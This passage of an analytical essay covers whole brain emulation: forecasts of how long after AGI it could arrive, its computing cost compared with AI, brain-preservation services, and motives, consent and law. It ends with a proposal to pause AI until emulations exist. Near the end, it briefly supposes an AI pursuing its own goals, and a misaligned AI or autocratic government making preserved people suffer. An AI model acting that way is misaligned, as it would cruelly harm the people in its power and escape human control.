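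His forecast of the late 2040s starts from today and assumes no AGI along the way, so it doesn't estimate the delay after AGI. If AGI came in 2032 and contributed nothing, his date would imply a delay of about 15 years, or 35 to 65 years with his full allowance for error. Two of his reasons for caution, hands-on lab skill and the cost of equipment, would matter much less if an AGI had capable robots and plenty of money.

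Amodei's pessimism about uploading is more surprising, because he expects AI to speed up neuroscience greatly. He counts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and be able to control laboratory equipment. He expects it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into 5 to 10 years. He calls mind uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but thinks technological and societal challenges will probably delay it beyond those 5 to 10 years.

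These two predictions are hard to reconcile with most forecasts of emulation without AGI. Sandberg's median of 2064 is 38 years away, or about four years at ten times the usual pace. Schons's most pessimistic date, in the late 2090s, is a little over 70 years away, or about seven at that pace. Either Amodei thinks emulation is much further off than they do, or he expects AI to speed it up less than the rest of neuroscience, or he gives a lot of weight to the societal challenges. He does not explain which, and says the subject could fill an essay of its own.

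Amodei and Schons may differ partly because they have different kinds of emulation in mind. Amodei describes uploading as capturing the pattern and dynamics of a human brain in software, which sounds like a personal emulation, while Schons is forecasting a generic one. Computing power is also the last obstacle in most successful runs of Sandberg's model, and faster biology would not make computers cheaper. Even so, Amodei's framework supports a delay of under ten years more strongly than his own conclusion suggests.

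His list of what limits intelligence helps explain the caution. It includes the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Emulation faces nearly all of these, though unpredictability is a less serious problem than it looks. A brain may be too chaotic for anyone to predict its exact activity a minute ahead, but an emulation only has to behave as the person might have behaved, and two runs of the same brain would also differ from each other.

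Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes uploads as a possible side effect of very rapid progress in biology. He writes that they "might someday" help people transcend their physical limitations but that they carry risks he finds disquieting. He gives no date, so the essay doesn't revise his earlier estimate. It suggests that one of the most prominent believers in fast AI-driven science might not want to hurry the development of uploads.

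### Why it could be faster

Amodei's window may be too long if AI keeps improving. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter objects that Amodei seems to imagine a million AIs staying slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The commenter sees no reason why progress would stop there and expects AIs to become far smarter, faster and more numerous. In a footnote quoted in the discussion, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects this to have less effect than people imagine because each increase in intelligence brings a smaller return.

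If a smarter AI only thinks faster, Amodei is right, because by Amdahl's law, waiting for experiments soon makes up almost all the time left. The commenter is right if a smarter AI also needs fewer rounds of experiments or can replace slow experiments with quick ones.

There are some reasons to think it could. Amodei estimates that most progress in biology comes from major new tools or techniques, which appear about once a year, and he counts expansion microscopy as one. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A molecular simulation of synapses that needs little computing power, if one is possible, would be especially valuable because it could replace months of growing neurons.

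Faster industry would also help. If robots can build factories and more robots, the number of microscopes and laboratories is no longer a fixed limit. The seven doublings of microscope output would take 14 months at one every two months, instead of three and a half years at one every six months. With abundant equipment, a failed attempt would also matter less, because a project could prepare hundreds of animal brains by slightly different methods and keep whichever worked best. Neither kind of acceleration shortens a three-week experiment on a synapse, so even with both, the delay would probably be a year or two rather than weeks.

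The optimistic plans from 2023 are weaker support than they seem, because they were not estimates of the delay after AGI. Robert McIntyre counted his five years from the workshop. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, asked how researchers could achieve uploading if advanced AI was ten years away. His plan, as summarized by the Foresight Institute, combines expansion microscopy with stains for synaptic receptors. Researchers would experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and AI would use the results to infer properties that a scan of dead tissue can't show directly. Automated slicing and many microscopes in parallel would then extend the method to a whole brain.

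This is close to the process in the fast schedule, which suggests that its outline does not depend on an invention only a superintelligence could make. The outline was plausible in 2023, but the missing parts were still hard. Dalrymple acknowledged problems with tracing axons and seeing neurons clearly, and thought researchers would have to validate the findings on human tissue.

### A forecast that measures from AGI

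Few forecasts date uploading relative to AGI. One comes from a 2024 question on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, on whether uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. By November 2025, the 76 forecasters who had answered put the chance at 1 percent (will_aldred 2024, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*).

Metaculus forecasters do seem to think AI can speed up biology. On a related question, 88 forecasters gave a 65 percent chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the contrast suggests that Metaculus forecasters, like Amodei, see uploading as much harder than the rest of medicine.

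The 1 percent is hard to interpret further. A third group also put the chance of uploading before AGI at 1 percent, and uploading before AGI would also count as uploading by five years after it. Taken literally, the two figures leave no probability for uploading to arrive during the five years after AGI. More likely, the forecasters thought both events very improbable and did not distinguish between tiny chances. The question also can't separate a delay of six years from one of sixty.

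It is also about whether uploading will have happened, which requires somebody to want it and pay for it. The 1 percent figure looks too low as an estimate of what would be technically possible, though it is easier to defend as an estimate of what people will do. If superintelligence came within two years of AGI, the schedule with a monkey stage, factory building and approval could just fit into the remaining three years. Several things would have to go well, but it is hard to be 99 percent sure that they won't.

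### Which assumptions give months, years or decades

Put side by side, most of the estimates turn out to cover different intervals:

| Estimate | Starts at | Stops at | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage schedule | Superintelligence | First running human emulation | 7–20 months |
| The same schedule with the additions | Superintelligence | Personal emulation observed for three years | 5–6 years |
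| McIntyre | May 2023 | Uploaded human brain | 5 years |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Mind uploading | Probably more than 5–10 years |
| will_aldred's question | AGI | Mind uploading | 99 percent chance of more than 5 years |
| Schons | 2026, without AGI | Generic emulation | About 20 years, possibly 40–70 |

Brain emulation could arrive within months of AGI only if superintelligence followed almost at once and robots and factories were ready to use. Simulations would also have to replace most experiments on neurons, a few rounds of work on mice would have to be enough, and people would have to accept an emulation that had behaved well for only a short time. Each of these is possible, but the schedule needs all of them, so a delay of months is better treated as a lower limit than as a forecast.

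Under less extreme assumptions, emulation would arrive two to ten years after AGI. AI removes nearly all the thinking time and much of the waiting in queues, but several rounds fail, manufacturers need time to expand, and researchers test monkeys before people. This range seems the most likely if AI continues to improve after AGI and an emulation project is well funded. A generic emulation would arrive near the start of the range and a personal one near the end.

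Emulation would arrive decades after AGI only if something blocked the methods that AI would use to save time. AI might stall at roughly human level without good robots, or governments might forbid the scans. Brains might also depend on so much molecular detail that even a large industry would need many years to record it. The most troubling scientific possibility is that scientists could learn the brain's slow update rules only by following living brains for ten years at a time. Three rounds would then take 30 years, because no amount of intelligence or equipment would make those brains age faster.

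## What an emulated person would cost to run beside an AI system

Someone will have to pay for the computers that run emulations, and the main economic reason to expect anyone to do so has been that emulations would be cheap, skilled workers. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) develops this idea in detail. In its scenario, an employer trains one emulated person, or "em", for a job and then copies the trained em a million times. Once about a thousand scanned people were competing for work in this way, almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware.

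Hanson also expected ems to be fast, typically running at 1,000 times human speed. He assumed the cost of running an em would be proportional to its speed, so a retired em could live very cheaply by slowing down. In a later essay, *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he predicted that the em population would grow towards trillions and the economy would double every month or faster. Biological humans would live on their investments.

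### What the case assumed about AI

This future requires ems to arrive while employers still need workers with human abilities. Hanson expected the technologies for emulation to be ready within about a century, and other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level by then. He based his estimate for AI on an informal poll of experienced AI researchers, who told him that their own subfields had covered only 5–10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He did this polling before large language models existed, and most forecasts now put AGI decades away at most.

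Hanson also considered a world where ordinary robots replace people directly. The economy might double every month there too, and people without assets, insurance or charity could starve. He thought ordinary robots might eventually displace ems as well. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said the em era might last only a year or two before something else followed. His economic case therefore applies to a limited period between the arrival of ems and the arrival of better AI, and that period may never begin if AI comes first.

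*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 he still expected ems to arrive before any other cheap AGI. In an interview that year on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years.

Ems that arrived after AI would have to compete with it on price. Price was already central to Hanson's account, in which the age of em begins once ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs (*When Simulations Replace Reality*, Scientific American).

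### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed model of a human brain. It divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how ions flow in each one. Its synapses briefly strengthen or tire with use, but it has no long-term learning. The computer updates every part of the model 10,000 times for each second of brain time, which takes:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations a second = 3 × 10¹⁷
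- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The synapses account for 98 percent of the total, which is also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind this model needs, so the model would need about 200,000 of them. The chip is about 15 times as fast at the large matrix multiplications behind most AI, but brain activity is too sparse and irregular for the model to use the circuits that do them.

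Even 200,000 chips would be too few, because they would also have to read 16 bytes of data for every synapse at every update. That is 27 million terabytes a second, and one H100 can read about three. Doing all of that reading would take about nine million chips, though reusing data might bring the number below a million.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 percent of updates, no signal has reached a given synapse. Between signals, the synapse's state decays along a known curve. A program can therefore ignore the synapse until the next signal arrives, then calculate its current state in one step of about 100 operations. At one signal a second, each synapse would need about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

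The neurons still need continuous updating, and they now account for about 95 percent of the work. The total falls by a factor of 44, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In practice, the reduction could be 10-fold to 50-fold, because chips handle scattered signals poorly and would have to send many of them to each other. Nobody has measured the reduction on tens of thousands of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues add that most simulation software doesn't yet support this method, and that it reduces the work less when neurons are densely connected and fire often.

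### Why memory sets the price

Long-term learning roughly doubles the computing a model needs. With less precise numbers, which are quicker to process, a model that learns would still need only about 5,000 H100s for its calculations. But it would also have to hold about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) of synapse data in fast memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Storing the synapses would therefore take several times as many chips as updating them.

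The number of chips can fall if modellers delete the weakest synapses, which is called pruning. The table gives rounded costs at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Synapses kept | Memory | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| After moderate pruning (central estimate) | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| After heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

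Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after this much pruning. Some of a person's memories may depend on weak synapses, so $80,000 is the safer figure for a personal emulation. The estimates assume 170 trillion synapses, and Schons's higher count would make the costs about 1.5 to 3 times as high.

Buying a supercomputer may, however, be a cheaper way to run an emulation than renting chips by the hour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the supercomputer El Capitan has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one unpruned person, and top supercomputers typically cost about $600 million. Spread over five years, that price comes to about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff, roughly a sixth of the rental estimate.

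The same hardware limits an emulation's speed. With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at human speed allows 100 microseconds per update. Running five times faster allows 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Running ten times faster allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation.

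Adding chips would shorten the calculation, but at Hanson's 1,000 times human speed each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, which limits how far apart the chips could be. Running an emulation more slowly would also save less than Hanson expected, because the computer has to store the whole emulation at any speed. A slow emulation would be much cheaper only if its data could move to slower, cheaper memory.

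### Compared with a human professional

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. On the central estimate, an hour of an emulated person's thought costs $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed, which is 200 or 40 times as much. Across the full range of rental estimates, it costs 20 to 400 times as much.

These ratios assume that the emulation works every hour it runs. If it slept and took time off like a person, each hour of work would cost about three times as much. Hanson proposed making a rested copy at the start of each working day and ending or retiring it by the end of the day. He thought this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original would not learn from the copy's work.

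Matching the professional's price would take five to eight halvings in the cost of computing. How long that takes depends on which part of a computer gets cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator as it was in 2004. In about 20 years, processing power grew 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold, so processing power doubled every 1.3 years and memory every 2.2. If costs fell as fast as memory grew, an emulation would match the professional's price in 12 to 17 years. If they fell as fast as processing power grew, it would take seven to ten.

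A few emulations might pay for themselves sooner. At $8,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $16 million, less than some chief executives earn. An employer might pay that for a copy of an exceptional person if neither AI nor another human could do the job as well.

### Compared with AI

A leading language model needs 8 to 16 chips per copy, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model at once. If future models need 100 chips per copy, the same 20,000 chips could still run 200 copies.

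The gap looks even larger for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At $10–30 per million tokens, writing it costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write it at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This comparison is unfair if the person's memo is better, or if the model reasons at length before it writes. But even if the model used 100 times as many tokens, the memo would cost at most $9.

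Cheaper computing wouldn't close this gap, because it makes AI cheaper too. Suppose AI can do a professional's work for the same $200 an hour when an emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much. By the time computing is cheap enough for the emulation to cost $200 an hour, the AI will cost between $1 and $5, even if its software hasn't improved. It probably will have, since AI developers can change anything that wastes computing, while the developers of an emulation have to keep whatever makes it that person.

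In Hanson's account, competition drives wages down towards the cost of the cheapest capable worker, which in this case would be an AI rather than an em. Some jobs might still need a human mind, but Hanson told MIT IDE that ems and humans are very close substitutes, and a living human could do most of those jobs for far less than an em.

The numbers of workers would also differ greatly from those he imagined. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 may be equivalent to about 40 million H100s. If they ran nothing else, they could run 2,000 emulated people.

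### Ways to make an emulation cheaper

Better hardware would leave the emulated person unchanged, because it would run the same model. Intel's Hala Point, a machine with chips designed to work more like neurons, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would support as many neurons as a human brain has, but matching its synapses would take 1,300. AI could design chips with more memory and better circuits for scattered signals. If those chips cut the cost fiftyfold, an hour of thought at five times human speed would cost $160, slightly less than the professional's. Chips specialised for emulation might help AI less, so they could also narrow the cost gap between emulation and AI, though they probably wouldn't close it.

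Coarser neuron models would reduce computation much more than the number of chips. In one of the simplest spiking models, a neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 in the five-compartment model. But memory determines the number of chips, and most of the memory holds synapses, so simpler neurons would mainly let the emulation run faster. The emulation might still be the same person, since it would keep that person's synapses, but only if the missing detail made little difference to how they think or learn. Leaving out long-term learning would save more memory, but the result would not be a personal emulation.

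Greater detail could make an emulation more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With just 100, updating the neurons would take about 46,000 H100s, more than storing all the synapses would.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate is much lower. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Eight H100s could do that for $16 an hour. But that software would not need to contain a particular person's memories, as an emulation would. The brain's wiring diagram alone, at 100 bits per synapse, would fill the memory of more than 25,000 H100s. Carlsmith's estimate, if it is right, is therefore stronger evidence for cheap human-level AI than for cheap emulation.

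Another possibility is to train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. The network could learn from the activity inside each brain region, which contains far more information than the person's behaviour. Training it to imitate the next few seconds of behaviour might be cheap. Training it to imitate how the person's beliefs and habits change over years would be harder, because the full emulation would have to live through those years to provide the data. Ten years of life at five times human speed would take two years and cost about $700 million on the central estimate. It would also be morally questionable to make an emulated person live through ten years to produce training data.

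A network that only reproduced the person's behaviour would be a simulation, like Zanichelli and colleagues' language model trained on a diary, and would lack any memory that never came up during training. Distillation has a better chance of producing the same person if the network learns only the general rules by which neurons respond and change, and applies them to the person's own synapses. This would reduce calculation, but the computer would still have to store all the synapses, which account for most of the cost.

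## Who would still want emulation once AI can do the work

An employer who only wanted a job done would choose AI, because an emulated person would cost far more to run. That leaves people who want emulation for other reasons. Some hope to survive as an emulation, some want a brain they can experiment on, and some want human minds to keep a role in a future that AI might otherwise run alone. Advanced AI could give some of these people what they want without emulating anyone.

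### Survival

Someone who wants to avoid dying may not need emulation if AI-driven medicine works well enough. If the rapid progress in biology that Amodei expects included a cure for ageing, a healthy 40-year-old would have little reason to have their brain sliced up for emulation. Medicine would keep the original brain alive, so the patient would not have to wonder whether a copy was really them.

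Even if ageing were cured, some injuries and diseases would still kill people because treatment was unavailable or had not been invented, as *Structural brain preservation* (2024) points out. A person who never aged but had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for a healthy 20-year-old today, would live about 1,400 years on average. An emulation might last longer, because backup copies of it could be kept in several places. But scanning destroys the brain, so a living person would have to become an emulation to get this protection. Few people with centuries of health ahead of them seem likely to accept that, at least until emulation has a long record of success.

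The motive is much stronger for people who will die before such cures exist. About 60 million people die every year, so cures ten years away will come too late for roughly 600 million. Those people could still be candidates for emulation, but only if somebody preserves their brains.

### Preserving a brain for later

McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, describe preservation as a speculative chance of survival for people whom medicine can no longer help. The main argument for it is that the brain is widely considered the seat of memory, personality and identity, so a preserved brain might contain what a later technology would need to restore the person.

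In conventional cryonics, technicians replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the body in liquid nitrogen to −196 °C. If this goes well, the tissue turns glassy instead of forming ice. The cold almost stops chemical change. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C drop.

The alternative is aldehyde fixation, in which technicians pump a relative of formaldehyde through the blood vessels to bond proteins and other large molecules in place. Neuroscientists prepare tissue for electron microscopes in much the same way. Fixation therefore preserves a brain well for scanning but leaves it in very poor condition to be revived.

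Fixation may not rule out biological revival. In the comments on Song's *Less Dead* (2026), Borys Wróbel, chief scientist of the preservation company Nectome, says the chemical bonds that fixation forms are reversible in principle. But he thinks reviving a fixed body would probably take nanotechnology about as advanced as repairing the damage from conventional cryonics would. Ordinary cures for living patients would not help people preserved by either method. For those with fixed brains, emulation looks like the shorter route, unless a superintelligence builds that nanotechnology first.

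Nectome became known in 2018 through MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*. It had already tried its method on the brain of an elderly woman, starting two and a half hours after her death. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* reported that about 25 people had joined a waiting list, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who paid a refundable deposit. Much of the publicity was hostile, and MIT soon ended its contract with the company (Fortune, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome*, 2018).

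In 2026, Nectome announced a service for terminally ill people who plan their deaths. The client travels to Oregon and takes lethal drugs under the state's assisted-dying law. The team must then start the preservation procedure within 12 minutes of death, and will store the whole body at −32 °C. *Nectome All That I Know* (2026), a report by a visitor who is also a customer, gives the list price as $250,000. Until the end of April, buyers could instead pay $100,000, or buy a transferable discount card for $20,000. The card's discount grows each year and covers the whole price after ten years.

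At the time of the visit, the company had practised on pigs and donated human bodies but had never preserved a client. The pigs were young and healthy, while clients may have diseased arteries and take hours to die. The visitor estimates a 45 percent chance that full preservation will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases.

Other companies charge less or have a different aim. Sparks Brain Preservation offers chemical fixation for $45,000 for the brain alone or $100,000 for the whole body, according to its *Services* page. Tomorrow Bio sells cryopreservation and offers to keep its customers preserved "until medical technology can extend your life", so it appeals to hopes for future medicine rather than emulation.

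### What a preserved brain might keep

In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 and asked them to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing a brain intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The median physician gave a 25.5 percent chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that reviving the patient might one day be possible. Asked more loosely whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9 percent found it plausible and 47.0 percent implausible.

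The same three researchers had already put similar questions to 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025), asking about the brain of an animal:

| Question about a well-preserved brain | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone decode at least some long-term memories from it? | Neuroscientists | 41% |
| Could anyone emulate it, using activity recordings from other animals of its species? | Neuroscientists | 40% |
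| Could anyone emulate it, using recordings from the same animal? | Neuroscientists | 62% |
| Does it hold enough information for possible revival? | Physicians | 25.5% |

These estimates are rough impressions. Decoding a few memories should be much easier than emulating a whole brain, yet the neuroscientists gave almost the same probability for both. Their answers about decoding clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the median of 41 percent falls between the two clusters. Only 7 to 12 percent of the neuroscientists invited took part, and two of the three researchers work at organisations involved in preservation. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, either because knowledge made them more confident or because enthusiasts had read more about it.

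Both surveys also assumed excellent preservation. A client would need the real procedure to go equally well, the storage to last, somebody to make emulation work and somebody to pay for it. If each of those four conditions had an even chance of being met, the physicians' 25.5 percent would fall below 2 percent. A dying person might still accept those odds, since the chance of emulation without preservation is zero.

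Preserved brains might have to be stored for about a century, since the neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation was around 2125. Song says preserved bodies will be stable in the cold for hundreds of years, and reports that synapses in a rat's brain were still traceable after about 12 hours at 60 °C. By the halving rule, that equals only about ten months at −32 °C. The brain might have lasted much longer, but this test doesn't show that it would last a century. If emulation follows AGI within ten years, people who expect AGI soon can expect a much shorter storage time, so they have more reason to think preservation could work for them.

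### Experimental brains

Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but is now less certain that it would. He puts more weight on its value to science. Researchers could try at least some experiments, for example in mental health research, on an emulation before trying them on living brains. They could silence one type of neuron, observe the effect, then restore the emulation's saved state and try another type, which nobody can do with a living person.

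AI may answer many of the same questions without an emulation. The network that Wang and colleagues built, for example, predicts activity in a mouse's visual cortex without emulating it. A hospital that only needs to predict which patients will respond to an antidepressant could train a model on earlier patients' records.

Predictive models are least reliable when they have no relevant examples to learn from. If a new drug blocks a receptor that no earlier drug has affected, data on past prescriptions would be of little use for predicting its effects. An emulation could show how blocking the receptor changes activity across the brain, but only if it included the receptor and other relevant molecules. An emulation that modelled little beyond wiring and electrical signals would leave them out.

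AI could also make emulations more useful by designing and running millions of experiments on them. Scientists might therefore still want emulations after advanced AI arrives, perhaps even more than before. But their research would not lead to many emulated people, because mouse emulations would be enough for much of it and a few generic human ones might be enough for most of the rest.

Experiments on human emulations also raise a moral problem that purely predictive models may avoid. An emulation is useful for studying depression only if it reproduces depression, and the better it does so, the more reason we have to think someone is suffering. Schons hopes emulations will also help explain consciousness. They could show which changes in brain activity alter what a subject reports. But a faithful emulation would report having experiences whether or not it had any, so it could not settle whether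 software can be conscious.

### Human minds in a future with AI

Karnofsky is interested in digital people mainly because of the civilisation they might create. In *The Most Important Century*, on Cold Takes, he imagines robots building settlements on other planets, with computers that could support huge numbers of people or "digital descendants". He thinks spreading through the galaxy would be harder without something like mind uploading. He does not claim that this expansion would be good, and he thinks AI with its own goals, rather than digital people, might be the main force in the world.

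AI would remove most of the practical need for people on such journeys, because machines could explore, mine and build, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to go. An emulated person could travel as a radio or laser signal if a suitable computer was waiting at the destination. An unpruned emulation, at 3.5 petabytes, would take about 11 months to send at a gigabit per second, plus the signal's travel time.

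Emulation is less useful to people who want to keep up with AI, because on present chips they would think only about five times as fast as they do now. It makes more sense for people who value understanding something themselves, even if an AI could tell them the answer.

People may still want emulation to help humans decide moral questions. The philosopher Toby Ord and others have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with its future. Emulated people could take part without ageing, and at five times human speed they could get through 500 years of discussion in a century. AI could supply arguments and find mistakes, but many people might still want humans to make the final decision.

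If medicine cured ageing, living people could take part for centuries too. Emulations would be faster and more numerous, but their numbers could be a problem, because someone who copied themselves a million times could outvote a city. Karnofsky describes a worse possibility, in which the designers of a virtual world make it reset whenever its society is about to change in a way they dislike, such as a particular religion losing its dominance. Emulated people in that world could deliberate forever without being free to make such changes.

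### Whether the copy would be the same person

Anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation has to believe that the emulation would be them, and philosophers disagree about this. On the psychological view, a person survives if their memories, character and ways of thinking continue, so a faithful emulation would be the same person. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, and software cannot continue its life however well it imitates the brain. Others think that survival requires an unbroken process, so they might accept replacing neurons one at a time with artificial ones, but not scanning a dead brain. Wiley and Koene, in a 2016 paper that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite, call the preference for gradual replacement a fallacy. Copies are a problem for the psychological view, because two emulations made from one scan would have equal claims to be the original but would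 be two different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued from similar cases that having a successor with the right psychological connections to you is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the successor is not strictly the same person.

Better AI would not settle whether an emulation is the same person as the original, because the emulation would remember the original's life and probably claim to be that person either way. Some physicians share philosophers' doubts. In the physician survey, 23 comments questioned whether revival would restore the same person, no matter how good the preservation was.

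People who care less about identity may be content with something much simpler than emulation. In 2014 Martine Rothblatt, a futurist and biotech executive, argued for "mindclones", which ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes as conscious software avatars. The article adds that only unconscious versions are available so far. A language model trained on old messages might satisfy a family that misses a dead parent's voice and jokes, but it would be little use to a parent who had wanted to go on living.

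### Harm, consent and the law

Nobody could try emulation and then go back to a living brain. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country allows preservation to start before the heart has stopped, even for a patient who has chosen assisted dying. In their survey, 44.3 percent of physicians thought it should be legal to start once such a patient was unconscious, and 28.8 percent thought it should not. Scanning a healthy volunteer would be a much bigger step, so the first personal emulations will probably be of people who have already died.

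A faulty emulation might suffer and be unable to say so. Researchers would probably make many flawed emulations before they made a good one, and a small error in the circuits for pain or fear could make an emulation's whole existence miserable. Cautious researchers would assume that an emulated brain can feel whatever the original could. They would then start with simple animals, run human emulations only briefly at first, and stop at any sign of distress. AI could watch for distress constantly, but it would have to infer suffering from activity and behaviour, and nobody knows how reliable that would be in software.

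People could also mistreat an emulation that worked perfectly, by copying it, altering it or refusing to let it stop. One reader of *Less Dead* asks whether people should prefer death if there is even a 2 percent chance that a misaligned AI or an autocratic government would use preservation to make them suffer for a billion years. Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would want to be cremated if war, tyranny or AI seemed to be ruining the world. Advanced AI makes emulation easier to achieve, but gives people who fear such a future a stronger reason to refuse emulation.

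No legal system has had to decide what a human emulation is. A preserved client is legally dead, so the heirs would normally have received the estate long before an emulation could ask for it back. If there were two copies of one person, a court would have to decide which of them was married or owed the mortgage. Until legislators acted, the law might treat an emulation as data belonging to whoever ran it.

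### How many people want it

Far more people express interest in preservation than arrange it. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, found that 20 percent of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and 6 percent had decided to do it. Six percent of American adults would be around 16 million people, but providers worldwide have preserved several hundred people and signed up thousands more. *Nectome All That I Know* puts the number of new cases at under 50 a year. Either the sample was unusual or most of those who said they had decided to sign up never did.

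Even these figures are only indirect evidence of demand for emulation, since some customers hope for biological revival and might refuse to be uploaded. Psychologists have studied attitudes to uploading itself. For example, Laakasuo and colleagues reported in 2021 that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, predicts approval of the technology, though people can approve of uploading without wanting to undergo it.

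Demand could grow quickly if people saw emulation working. Song expects that 0.1 to 1 percent of people will seriously consider preservation once impressive uploads have shown that fixed brains keep the necessary information. She has a commercial interest in preservation, and many who consider it won't buy it. Still, 0.1 percent of the people who die each year would be 60,000, more than a thousand times the number preserved each year now.

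### Who would pay and who would decide

Emulation for survival could begin with far less demand than Hanson's economy of emulated workers, which depends on employers wanting them in enormous numbers. If one person in a million worldwide wanted it and could pay $1 million, together they would raise about $8 billion, close to the $10 billion equipment cost assumed in the fastest schedule. Much of that cost would not recur, because later customers could use largely the same update rules and the same microscopes.

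AI would make emulation more affordable by doing most of the skilled work cheaply and by making some potential customers richer. One commenter on *Less Dead* was leaning towards buying a $100,000 preservation largely because of gains on AI-related investments, though they had learned nothing new about Nectome. Running an emulation at human speed would still cost about $700 million a year at today's rental prices. But customers could wait for prices to fall, because a stored scan costs little to keep and an emulation can be paused.

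People who are already preserved cannot pay for anything more. Nectome plans to set aside enough money to store each client for 100 years, which the visitor estimates at about $30,000 each. The money would not cover a scan, so relatives, a charity or a government would have to pay the rest.

Other people would also have to decide whether to emulate a preserved person. Nectome plans to record whether clients would accept uploading or prefer to wait for biological revival, and whether they want to be among the first. A separate non-profit organisation would have legal control of the bodies and would have to apply those instructions to technologies the clients had never seen. The organisation would need computers, and whoever controlled them might prefer to use them for AI.

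A small group of enthusiasts might be able to pay for emulation but unable to stop a majority from banning it. Concerns about fairness could add to the opposition. Among the 221 physicians who left comments in the 2025 survey, 22 defended patients' right to choose preservation but also worried about unequal access for rich and poor. Song expects the politics to change if preservation becomes common, because people will vote to protect relatives in storage. Only several hundred people have been preserved so far, so their relatives are a very small bloc of voters. But a project would need permission in only one place. Assisted dying is illegal in much of the world, yet people from anywhere can travel to Oregon, Vermont or Switzerland for it.

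## Pausing AI to build emulations first

Some people want emulation for a purpose that has a deadline. They hope emulated people could help humanity deal with superintelligence, so the emulations would have to exist before the superintelligence does. On most forecasts AI will win that race, so the plan is to hold it back:

1. Governments halt AI development at some point below superintelligence.
2. Researchers use the AI that already exists to speed up work on emulation.
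3. Emulated people work out how to make superintelligence safe, or help to oversee it.

Building emulations first is attractive because an emulated person would start out with human values. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have to create acceptable goals in a system built from scratch, whereas a faithful copy of a decent person would already have them.

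The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) thinks alignment research is "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. According to a footnote, two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would rather humanity "pursue human cognitive enhancement (e.g., via uploading)" and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. In its newsletter, MIRI hopes for agreements between governments that would stop frontier AI "for a very long time".

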